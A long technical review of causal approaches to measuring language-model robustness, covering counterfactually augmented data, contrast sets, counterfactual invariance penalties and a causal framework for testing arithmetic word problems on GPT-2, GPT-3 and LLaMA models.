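With enough edits, a model that answers every question correctly with probability 0.9, whatever the edit, would have $V_{\text{item}}$ close to zero and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ close to 0.09. Nearly all the variance would then count as sensitivity to edits that have no effect. With one run per prompt, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is therefore only an upper limit on the effect of the edits. Running Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero should have reduced this problem, but how much of it remains is unknown.

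*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses repeated runs to split the variance among questions, prompt variants and reruns. Averaging over more of each reduces its contribution to the error, but it does not help with the choice of scoring method or temperature, so the paper recommends reporting how the result changes with those choices. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise distinguishes rerunning a prompt, which tests whether a computation repeats, from changing the prompt, which tests whether the measurement is robust.

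The shared draws in the last column of the table come from Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. They wrote text generation as a structural causal model. At step $i$, the model $M$ turns the text so far, $S_{i-1}$, into a list of probabilities $D_i$, and a sampler combines that list with random noise $U_i$ to choose the token $T_i$:

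$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}, M), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i)$$

A common sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. To compare two models, Corvelo Benz and colleagues apply $do(M = m)$ and $do(M = m')$ while keeping the prompt and all the random numbers the same. Two identical models then give identical answers, whereas with independent random numbers their answers would differ on some questions. The long-run average scores stay the same, but for similar models they become reliable with up to 75% fewer samples.

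Sharing draws can also change which model wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues constructed a case in which they ranked three models by how often each beat the others, and the model that came last with independent draws came first with shared draws. They say randomness may have "confounded" such rankings, but independent noise is not a common cause. The rankings differ because, with independent draws, a model can win merely because its draws were luckier.

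Their experiments share draws between models that answer the same prompt. With the same equations, an experimenter can hold the model and the noise fixed and change only the prompt, as a test of an edit requires. For one-word answers, this would give the last column of the table. For long answers, the benefit would probably fade after the first token that differs, because the same random numbers would then apply to different texts. The equations also treat $D_i$ as a fixed function of the text and the model. On real hardware, batch size can affect it too, so two runs with the same prompt and the same random numbers may still produce different outputs.

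## Human-edited reviews: edits meant to change the label

A synonym swap or a new prompt format should not change the correct answer, but the edit in a sensitivity test should, as when "awful" replaces "great" in the noodle review. A classifier that relied on the mention of noodles would still label the edited review positive.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a sports film's "worst ever" scenes to its "wildest ever" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another changed a description of the world of Atlantis from fantastic to "supposed to be fantastic". Researchers call a dataset that combines originals with such revisions counterfactually augmented data.

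Kaushik and colleagues started with 2,500 reviews, half of them positive, and had two workers revise each one. After inspecting the revisions, they kept one per review, chosen at random. They rejected both revisions for 60 reviews, which left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

Two workers who revised the same review rarely changed the same words. On average, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either changed, and only 16.2% in the longest reviews. The instruction "Make this review negative" is therefore what epidemiologists call a compound treatment, and results from the dataset average over the editing habits of 518 workers.

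The workers also edited sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Given the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", the hypothesis "Students are indoors" is an entailment, and a worker made it a contradiction by rewriting it to say the students are on the soccer field. Workers revised the hypothesis once for each of the other two labels and did the same for the premise, so each original pair has four revisions. Other workers checked the labels. The training set has about 1,670 original pairs and 6,664 revised ones.

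### Training on one version and testing on the other

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of two of the sentiment classifiers. The linear one gives each word a weight and adds up the weights.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
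| Both sets together | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear classifier does no better than chance on the revised reviews when trained on the originals, and only somewhat better than chance on the originals when trained on the revised reviews. It learns from the originals that "horror" predicts a negative label and "romantic" a positive one. The workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so a negative horror review revised to be positive still contains "horror". When the training data include both versions, "horror" appears equally often under both labels and loses its weight.

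Kaushik and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original reviews after deleting every word the workers had changed. The remaining text should fit either label, yet the linear classifier still scored 57.8% on intact reviews. BERT scored 49.2%, so the remaining text did not help it.

BERT's drop from 87.4% to 82.2% is much smaller than the linear classifier's, and the change in sentiment may not explain all of it. Another BERT classifier could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, against 50% by chance, so the editing left traces. The study has no reference edit, a harmless edit whose effect serves as a baseline. If workers had also rewritten a similar number of words without changing the sentiment, the experiment could have separated the effect of the new label from the effect of the editors' style.

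Testing on unedited text avoids this problem. BERT trained on both original and edited reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on tweets and 89.4% on Yelp reviews. When trained on the same number of reviews, all of them original, it scored 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3%.

On inference pairs, BERT trained on the originals scored 72.2% on original pairs but 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise, where always giving the most common label would score about 35%. Many hypotheses in the source dataset, SNLI, reveal their labels even without the premise. A network trained on only the hypotheses from all 500,000 or so pairs scored 69% on the original test. It scored 15.4% on pairs with a revised premise, far below chance, because the hypothesis still suggested the old label.

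### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommended label-changing edits for testing only. They wanted experts, preferably the people who built the dataset, to edit test items in small ways that usually change the right answer. The edited versions of one original item form a contrast set. The editors don't look at any model's answers, so their edits, unlike TextFooler's, don't target one model's weaknesses.

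Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. In one, a parser had to identify the word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of cases. It had apparently learned which of the two words usually goes with "with" and made little use of the rest of the phrase.

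BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original film reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. Humans scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edits had not simply made the task harder. But on Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, human accuracy fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so part of the model's drop may reflect harder or less clear questions.

Gardner and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. For the film reviews it was 77.8%, lower than the 84.2% accuracy on the edited reviews mostly because the model has to be right twice. A model whose errors on the two versions were unrelated would score about 79%, since $0.938 \times 0.842 \approx 0.79$. They also warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, because a model can pass every edit the experts thought of and fail on others.

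### A linear model of the edits

The original study borrowed the language of causality without writing down a causal model. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, acknowledged that the causal model behind the method had remained unclear, and proposed a simple one with linear equations and Gaussian noise. In terms of the noodle review, let $z$ be the writer's temperament, $x_1$ the praise, $x_2$ the exclamation marks and $y$ the label that a reader gives the text:

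$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = ax_1 + u_y$$

The $u$ terms are independent noise. Only praise affects the label, but exclamation marks are correlated with praise because temperament influences both. A least-squares fit, which minimises the squared error, gives praise a weight of $a$ and exclamation marks a weight of zero, so confounding alone does not make this classifier rely on punctuation.

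That changes if the classifier has only a blurred reading of praise, $\tilde{x}_1 = x_1 + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ has variance $v$. When $a$, $b$, $c$ and all the other variances equal 1, the formulas in the paper reduce to

$$w_1 = \frac{3}{3 + 2v}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{v}{3 + 2v}$$

With $v = 1$, the weights are 0.6 for praise and 0.2 for exclamation marks. With $v = 3$, both are one third, and as $v$ grows they approach 0 and one half. Exclamation marks indicate temperament, which indicates how much praise the blurred reading has missed. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of the text, learned from limited data, acts much like this blur.

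When an editor sets the praise in a review independently of the reviewer's temperament, the causal graph no longer has an arrow from temperament to praise. Exclamation marks in the edited data then carry no information about the label, so their weight is zero no matter how noisy the reading of the praise is.

The label can also cause the text. Suppose $y$ is the diner's real opinion. The opinion produces the praise, and a confounder links the opinion to another property that produces the exclamation marks. Praise is then an imperfect sign of the opinion, so a classifier gives weight to both features even if it measures the praise without error. In this version, the edit is an intervention on the opinion, which the editor simulates by writing the review that the opposite opinion would have produced.

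Kaushik and colleagues tested the account by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. If the words that editors changed correspond to $x_1$, replacing them should make a classifier rely more on the unreliable features and reduce its accuracy most on text from other sources. Replacing the unedited words should do the reverse. Replacing all the edited words lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp reviews. Replacing the unedited words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp.

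BERT's results fit the theoretical model less well. BERT lost 31.4 points on Yelp when the edited words were replaced with noise, but it also lost 13.6 points when the unedited words were. In the inference experiment, the amount of scrambled text may explain part of the difference, because Kaushik and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten words that people had marked as relevant, and many of those pairs had few other words. The experiments show that the edited words carry information that transfers to new sources, but not whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, because the theoretical model predicts the same pattern either way.

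### Edits that cover only some of the relevant features

Both versions of the linear model use one feature to represent everything that properly determines the label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) considers the case where several features determine the label and editors change only some of them. If a premise mentions two children eating pizza, the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often under both labels, and a classifier learns to ignore it, just as it learned to ignore "horror".

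To formalise this, Joshi and He let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 and split the text into relevant features $x_r$ and spurious features $x_s$:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, \sigma_s^2 I)$$

Nothing in such data tells a classifier which features are spurious, so a least-squares fit uses both. An edit adds a vector to the text and reverses the label:

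$$(x,\; y) \;\longrightarrow\; (x + y\,[z_r, z_s],\; -y)$$

The best edit, with $z_r = -2\mu_r$ and $z_s = 0$, gives the relevant features the values they would have had under the opposite label and leaves the spurious features unchanged. In the combined data, the same values of $x_s$ then appear with both labels, so $x_s$ is uncorrelated with the label and the fitted classifier does not use it.

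Now split the relevant features into $x_{r1}$, which the editors change, and $x_{r2}$, which they don't. The correlation between $x_{r2}$ and the label cancels in exactly the same way, so the classifier ignores $x_{r2}$ too. Whether this is worse than having no edits depends on how much of the relevant signal the edits cover. Let $m = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$, and suppose that $\lVert\mu_r\rVert$, $\lVert\mu_s\rVert$ and both variances equal 1. Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared difference from the ideal classifier's output on data where the spurious features have nothing to do with the label. Working this out gives

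$$\text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{error with partial edits} = \frac{1 - m}{2(1 + m)}$$

Partial edits do more harm than good if $m$ is below one half. (Joshi and He give the threshold as about 0.767, but that does not follow from the assumptions they state.)

They then sorted the revised inference pairs by type of edit and trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training, on 700 originals and 700 revisions of a single type. The baseline used the same number of pairs, all unrevised. The table shows accuracy on revised pairs of three types.

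| Training data | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| With replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| With inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one type of edit usually helped the model on that type and hurt it on the others. But training on replaced phrases, a broad category, also helped with replaced and inserted words. In a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, training on replaced words beat the baseline on every other type of edit tested. Including more types of edit, while keeping the number of inference pairs at 1,400, raised accuracy on MNLI, an inference dataset with text from more varied sources.

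In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had already compared RoBERTa trained on the full augmented set of 8,300 inference pairs with RoBERTa trained on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary pairs each. The augmented data gave no advantage on MNLI. It did give better results than the 1,700 original pairs alone, but almost any larger dataset would. The augmented set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary samples, because an edited sentence repeats most of its source. If editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one, they see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

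The edits also strengthened a shortcut. In SNLI, hypotheses with words such as "no" or "not" are usually contradictions, and an editor can easily create another contradiction by inserting one of these words. Joshi and He found that contradictions made up an even larger share of the negated hypotheses after the revisions. One stress test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change its truth. RoBERTa scored 49.6% on this test after training on augmented data and 57.5% after training on the same number of original pairs. Huang and colleagues found that training on the augmented data led to worse results on this test than training on the 1,700 originals alone.

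Minimal edits may suit inference less well than sentiment, because almost any word in a hypothesis can decide the label, while reviewers usually repeat their opinion in many places. Larger edits may also help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings these rewrites were better training data than the human edits. The human edits remain a common baseline, and *CoBA* (2025) compares its method with them on newer classifiers.

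### Which way the arrow points

The linear model gave the same advice whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, showed that the direction matters when a researcher has no edited text and has to rely on ordinary data. Let $Z$ be a property that should not affect the prediction, and $X(z)$ the counterfactual text in which $Z$ has the value $z$. Counterfactual invariance means that changing $Z$ never changes the output of the predictor $f$:

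$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Ordinary data never include both $X(z)$ and $X(z')$, so we cannot check invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues asked what pattern an invariant predictor would produce in the data we do observe. They show that such a predictor can depend only on $W$, the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence. Any independence between $W$ and $Z$ therefore also holds between the prediction $f(X)$ and $Z$, and the causal graph determines which independence that is.

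Suppose first that the label causes the text, as when a critic's rating $Y$ shapes a film review, and let $Z$ be the film's genre. Fans of romances may rate all films generously, which links genre to rating. The link from $Z$ to $W$ runs through $Y$, so $Z$ and $W$ are independent among reviews with the same rating. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". It need not satisfy $f(X) \perp Z$, because if romances get better ratings, even a perfect predictor will predict good ratings for them more often.

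When the text causes the label, the result is different. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful ($Y$) after reading it, and $Z$ is the review's sentiment. Book buyers may be both cheerful reviewers and generous voters, so the type of product, $U$, is a confounder. The path from $W$ to $Z$ is now

$$W \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z$$

Two arrows meet at $Y$, so it is a collider, and a path through a collider is closed unless we hold the collider fixed. $W$ and $Z$ are therefore independent, and an invariant predictor satisfies $f(X) \perp Z$. Comparing only reviews with the same label would open the path. A review that got helpful votes from stingy voters probably had more substance than one that got them from generous voters, so substance and sentiment would be correlated among helpful reviews.

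Selection reverses this result. Suppose there is no confounder, but a review enters the dataset only if some condition $S$ holds that depends on both votes and sentiment. The path is then

$$W \rightarrow Y \rightarrow S \leftarrow Z$$

Every review in the dataset has met the selection condition, which holds the collider $S$ fixed and opens the path. Holding $Y$ fixed closes the path, so the independence condition is again $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. This requires that sentiment has no causal effect on helpfulness through the text. If cheerful reviewers wrote longer and more helpful reviews, holding $Y$ fixed would open another path.

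| How the data arose | What an invariant predictor satisfies |
|---|---|
| Label causes text | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Text causes label, with confounding but no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Text causes label, with selection but no confounding or real effect of $Z$ | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a training penalty. The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of $Z$, and the conditional penalty measures the same difference among texts with the same label. They trained BERT on Amazon clothing reviews with each penalty. In a synthetic test, they added a meaningless suffix to "the" and "and" to represent $Z$, correlated the suffix with the rating, and then swapped it. In this test, the label causes the text. The conditional penalty cut the flip rate to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal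 penalty.

They also used real sentiment as $Z$. When BERT predicted helpfulness, where the text causes the label, the marginal penalty made it less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. When BERT predicted whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, where the product causes the text, the conditional penalty made it less sensitive to these swaps, and the marginal penalty made it more sensitive than no penalty did. The penalty that matched the causal structure also gave the best accuracy when the correlation between sentiment and label changed. Without a penalty, the helpfulness predictor did worse than chance when that correlation was strong and opposite to the one in training.

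These experiments suit the theory better than most real data would. Veitch and colleagues created the confounding by setting different thresholds of helpful votes for positive and negative reviews, so they knew the causal graph. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a predictor can satisfy the right one and still change its prediction when $Z$ changes. For many texts, the causal direction is debatable. A critic's opinion causes a film review, but if the label comes from an annotator who read the review, the text causes the label.

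Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested invariant risk minimisation, which doesn't require choosing between the two penalties. The method trains a classifier on two or more datasets that differ in the strength of a shortcut, and penalises it if a different classifier would suit any of them better. In each of three datasets, which together covered both causal directions, they created shortcuts in three ways: through the label itself, a confounder or selection. When they reversed the shortcut at test time, the method beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. When the shortcut still held, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training. The method still requires causal knowledge, because the researcher has to know how to divide the data so that the shortcut varies. The study used fixed text representations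 from DistilBERT, a small model from 2019.

### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Invariance is the wrong goal for a word such as "not". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that researchers call both film directors' names and negation words spurious, although only the names are irrelevant to the label. They separate the two with a pair of probabilities from Pearl's work. Let $Y(X_i = x_i)$ be the label that a text would have if feature $X_i$ were $x_i$. For a given context, meaning the rest of the text,

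$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\, Y = y\big)$$

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\, Y \neq y\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing a feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding it would produce the label. A director's name scores low on both when averaged over contexts.

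Negation has high necessity and low sufficiency. In one example, the premise says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise only because of the word "not". But adding "not" seldom creates a contradiction by itself. If a premise leaves open whether a man is rich, neither "He is rich" nor "He is not rich" contradicts it.

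A researcher can test whether a model relies on a director's name by changing the name and counting how often the prediction changes. The same test is useless for "not", because deleting the word also changes the correct label. To find out whether the model treats "not" as sufficient for a label, the researcher has to keep the word and change its context. This introduces new features, so the test becomes a compound edit.

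Joshi and colleagues demonstrated the problem using word overlap, another necessary feature, since hypotheses that repeat the premise's words are often entailments. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% when the pairs came from MNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a challenge set built to expose this shortcut. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so the low score may reflect unfamiliarity with them as much as reliance on overlap.

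*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts counterfactual invariance with another definition of a spurious feature, based on the requirement that no single feature should predict the label on its own. Joshi and colleagues argue that neither requirement holds for necessary features, so this definition does not help with negation either. Veitch and colleagues nevertheless improved BERT's accuracy on the hardest groups of MNLI pairs by applying their conditional penalty to negation. The two results are compatible because the penalty only requires that pairs with the same label get similar predictions whether or not they contain negation. A perfect classifier that relied on every "not" would meet that requirement.

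The same distinction matters for models that write open-ended answers. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They found that standard reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that a separate reward model scores highly, improved responses overall but widened the quality gap between demographic groups. The reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person.

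Demir and colleagues' remedy penalises gaps only for pairs where the difference should not matter. To compare answers about a woman and a man, it swaps the gendered words in one answer and scores both answers under the same prompt, so the reward model's reaction to the prompt cancels out. The method reduced the gaps without lowering overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers when race or gender was relevant. Because both prompts exist, it does not need to infer a missing text from a causal graph. It still depends on a causal judgement about each pair, which they made using a labelling policy they developed with domain experts.

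## Math word problems tested with an explicit causal graph

In arithmetic, anyone can work out how an edit to a problem should affect the answer, whereas deciding whether a person's race or gender should affect an answer can take expert judgement. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) used this to give robustness tests a formal causal basis in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*. They drew a causal graph of how a model might solve a school word problem, then chose edits that test particular arrows in the graph. Jin's doctoral thesis later classed the approach as behavioural interpretability, which means studying a model by varying its inputs and observing its outputs, without looking at its internal states.

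In one of the problems, Mark has 12 trees in his backyard and plants 13 more, and the model has to calculate how many trees he has now.

### The variables and the arrows

A word problem consists of a template $T$, which is the text with gaps for the numbers, and the operands $N$, which fill the gaps. The template contains the operations $O$, here a single addition, and the surface form $S$, which is all the wording that has no bearing on the arithmetic, such as the fact that Mark is planting trees and not buying them. The operations and operands determine the correct result $G$, and $R$ is the model's answer. As a structural causal model, this is

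$$T = (O, S), \qquad G = f_O(N), \qquad R = h(S, O, N, G, U)$$

where $f_O$ carries out the operations, $h$ is whatever the language model does, and $U$ is random noise. For Mark's trees, $f_O(12, 13) = 25$.

Arrows run from $T$ to $O$ and $S$, from $O$ and $N$ to $G$, and from $G$ to $R$. A sound reasoner needs only these arrows, because it reads the operation $O$ from the text $T$, applies it to the numbers $N$ to get the result $G$, and gives that result as its answer $R$. The graph for a language model has extra arrows that run straight to $R$ from $S$, $N$ and $O$. With an arrow from $S$ to $R$, the answer might change when the trees become seashells. An arrow from $N$ to $R$ could exist because some numbers are common in the training text. For example, a model might get 100 + 100 right partly because 100 appears there so often.

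### Two ways to change the numbers

Changing 12 + 13 to 12 + 20 changes the correct result from 25 to 32. This can affect the model's answer through the result ($N \to G \to R$) or directly ($N \to R$). Changing 12 + 13 to 10 + 15 keeps the result at 25. The wording and operation also stay the same, so $N$ is the only input to the equation for $R$ that changes. Apart from random noise, any change in the model's answer must then come from the direct path $N \to R$.

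Stolfo and colleagues express this as two averages. Let $P$ be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before the edit, $P'$ the probabilities after $do(N = n')$, and $\delta$ a measure of the difference between them. The total causal effect (TCE) and direct causal effect (DCE) are

$$\text{TCE}(N \text{ on } R) = \mathbb{E}_{n' \sim P(N)}\big[\delta(P, P')\big], \qquad \text{DCE}(N \to R) = \mathbb{E}_{n' \sim P(N \mid G)}\big[\delta(P, P')\big]$$

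The formulas differ only in which new operands they allow. The formula for the direct effect allows only operands that give the same result. The formula for the total effect allows any operands, although in the experiments the new ones always changed the result. A sound reasoner has a direct effect of zero, which the paper calls robustness, and a high total effect, which it calls sensitivity.

The textbook way to hold a mediator fixed, changing the operands while forcing $G$ to stay at 25, is impossible here because the correct result of 12 + 20 cannot be 25. The direct effect therefore covers only replacements that preserve the result. Operands and results run from 1 to 300 in this study, so Mark's problem has 23 such replacements (including 13 + 12) and more than 44,000 that change the result. Most of the 44,000 also involve much larger numbers, which may be harder to add for reasons unrelated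 to the change of result.

### Why the operation cannot change alone

A word problem expresses its operation only through words, so changing the operation also changes the surface form. Turning Mark's addition into a subtraction, for example, requires replacing "plants" with something like "cuts down". Stolfo and colleagues swapped whole templates and kept the numbers, though they remark that careful minimal edits by people would be ideal, like those Kaushik and colleagues commissioned for film reviews.

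In one kind of swap, the operation stays the same. A problem about 6 cases of 17 T-shirts becomes a problem about 17 friends who each need 6 tickets for a roller coaster, and the result is 102 both times. In the other kind, the operation changes. Sean, who has 23 whistles and 6 more than Charles, gives way to Jovana, who adds 6 pounds of shells to the 23 in her bucket, so 23 − 6 becomes 23 + 6. The two averages are

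$$\text{DCE}(S \to R) = \mathbb{E}_{t' \sim P(T \mid O)}\big[\delta(P, P')\big], \qquad \text{TCE}(T \text{ on } R) = \mathbb{E}_{t' \sim P(T)}\big[\delta(P, P')\big]$$

The template affects the answer only through $S$ and $O$, so comparing the two effects gives some idea of how much the operation matters, but it doesn't quantify the effect of $O$. Suppose a model changes its answer in 95% of the swaps that keep the operation and 97% of the swaps that change it. The operation may still matter a lot to this model, because the new wording alone changes nearly every answer, so changing the operation as well can't raise the rate much.

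### Two measures that can disagree

One choice for $\delta$ is simply whether the answer changed. It is 1 if the model's most probable number is different after the edit and 0 otherwise, and its average is a flip rate. The other choice, relative change in confidence, uses the probabilities of the old correct result $g$ and the new one $g'$:

$$\delta_{\text{rcc}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(g) - P'(g)}{P'(g)} + \frac{P'(g') - P(g')}{P(g')}\right)$$

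Here are two invented models that receive 12 + 13 and then 12 + 20.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 25, before and after | 0.02, then 0.0001 | 0.8, then 0.1 |
| Probability of 32, before and after | 0.0001, then 0.02 | 0.1, then 0.8 |
| Most probable answer, before and after | 20, then 20 | 25, then 32 |
| Changed answer | 0 | 1 |
| Relative change in confidence | 199 | 7 |

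Model A scores far higher than model B on confidence, even though model B solves both problems and model A solves neither. Model A's probabilities for the correct results are tiny, but they change by a factor of 200 in the right direction.

When the edit preserves the result, $g$ and $g'$ are the same number. If the model gives it probability $a$ before the edit and $b$ after, the formula reduces to

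$$\delta_{\text{rcc}} = \frac{(a - b)^2}{2ab}$$

This depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $b$, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 counts the same as a fall from 0.002 to 0.001. It also has no upper limit. If the probability stays the same in 99 pairs and falls by a factor of 1,000 in one, the average over the 100 pairs is about 5, compared with 0.25 if the probability halves in every pair.

### Thirteen models and one token

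Stolfo and colleagues took their problems from three public collections, the newest from 2021. They kept the ones that ask "How many" and turned each question into a statement that stops just before the answer, such as "the number of trees that he will have is". This produced 437 templates with two operands and 307 with three. The model had to give the answer as the next token, so it could not write out any intermediate steps.

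The thirteen models were five sizes of GPT-2, four open models from EleutherAI, and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. For most models, the experimenters generated 500 pairs of problems per template for each kind of edit, but they had the resources for only 20 with GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX, the largest EleutherAI model. That still gives 8,740 two-operand pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain the large differences between models.

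The smallest models hardly reacted to any edit. The distilled version of GPT-2 favoured round results such as 10, 20 and 30, a bias that makes a model look robust even if it isn't solving the problem. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the two largest EleutherAI models, did well when measured by confidence. The total effect of the numbers was 30 times their direct effect for GPT-J and 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX. But GPT-NeoX changed its answer only 5.2 percentage points more often when the correct result changed than when it stayed the same.

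The main result concerns the 175-billion-parameter Davinci versions of GPT-3. Measured by changed answers, the total effect of the numbers on Davinci-003 exceeded the direct effect by 84 points. The direct effect was 0.17, so the total effect must have been close to 1. For the wording, the total effect exceeded the direct effect by 76 points. The Davinci models were at least as sensitive to irrelevant wording as to changes in the numbers that left the result the same, while the models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) were more sensitive to the numbers.

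However, GPT-3 Davinci had the highest direct effect on confidence of all the models, which would make it the least robust by that measure. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that it kept giving the same answer while the probability of the correct result varied. A few pairs with extreme ratios could also have raised the average.

The paper then examined whether size or instruction tuning explained the improvement. In Meta's LLaMA family, the gap between total and direct effect widened with size. But the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a larger gap (9.0 points) than the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, so size alone does not explain the differences between models. Alpaca, the same LLaMA model with instruction tuning, had a gap of 9.5 points. Its direct and total effects were both lower, so it reacted less to changes in the problems overall. OpenAI had not published enough about how it trained the Davinci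 models to settle the question.

On problems with three operands, Davinci-003's direct effect rose from 0.17 to 0.87, meaning the model changed its answer in 87% of the pairs where the correct result stayed the same. Because a total effect cannot exceed 1, it could be at most 0.13 higher than the direct effect.

Ordinary inaccuracy could produce these figures, even though they look like a collapse in robustness. Suppose a model independently answers each version of a problem correctly with probability $\alpha$, and never gives the same wrong answer to both. Its answer stays the same only if it is right both times, so its direct effect is $1 - \alpha^2$. A direct effect of 0.17 then corresponds to an accuracy of 91%, and 0.87 to an accuracy of 36%. A model that often fails at two-step sums would get the higher score even if no particular number had special influence on it.

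The three-operand problems were probably much harder because the models weren't allowed to write out their working. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), a study of causal reasoning problems, step-by-step reasoning often made models more robust to changes in content and irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, gave nearly the same pattern of judgements in all eight conditions.

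### What the scores leave open

A changed answer counts towards the total effect even if the new answer is wrong. The table applies four simple rules to Mark's trees.

| Model's rule | 12 + 13 | 10 + 15 | 12 + 20 | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers | 25 | 25 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the numbers and 1 more | 26 | 26 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Always answer 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
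| Repeat the second number | 13 | 15 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

A model whose answers are always 1 too high gets every problem wrong but scores perfectly on both effects, so the effects need to be read alongside accuracy. Stolfo and colleagues report that accuracy follows a similar trend across models. They also compared templates, counting a problem as solved if the correct result was among the model's ten most probable numbers. On the confidence measure, accuracy correlated positively with the total effects (0.24 for the numbers and 0.49 for the template) and negatively with the direct effects (−0.26 for the numbers and −0.36 for the wording). They take this as support for the framework. The correlations are modest, so the confidence scores do not simply measure accuracy, but they do not report the same comparison for changed answers.

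The edits to the wording are harder to interpret than the edits to the numbers. Replacing the T-shirts with a roller coaster is a compound edit because it changes the topic, the sentence structure and the role of each number (6 is first the number of cases, then the number of tickets per person). Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only a subset of possible wordings, since nobody can try them all.

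The graph also can't represent a model misreading which operation a problem requires. Sean's problem calls for subtraction but contains the word "more", which suggests addition. Suppose the experimenter replaces it with a problem in which Sean gives away 6 of his 23 whistles. The operation and the result stay the same, but the new problem is easier to understand. A model that answers 29 to the original and 17 to the replacement has misunderstood the original wording, which is relevant because it determines the operation. The test nevertheless counts the change in the answer as a direct effect of irrelevant wording. A graph could avoid this by including the operation as the model understood it, though the experimenter would have to infer that from answers such as 29.

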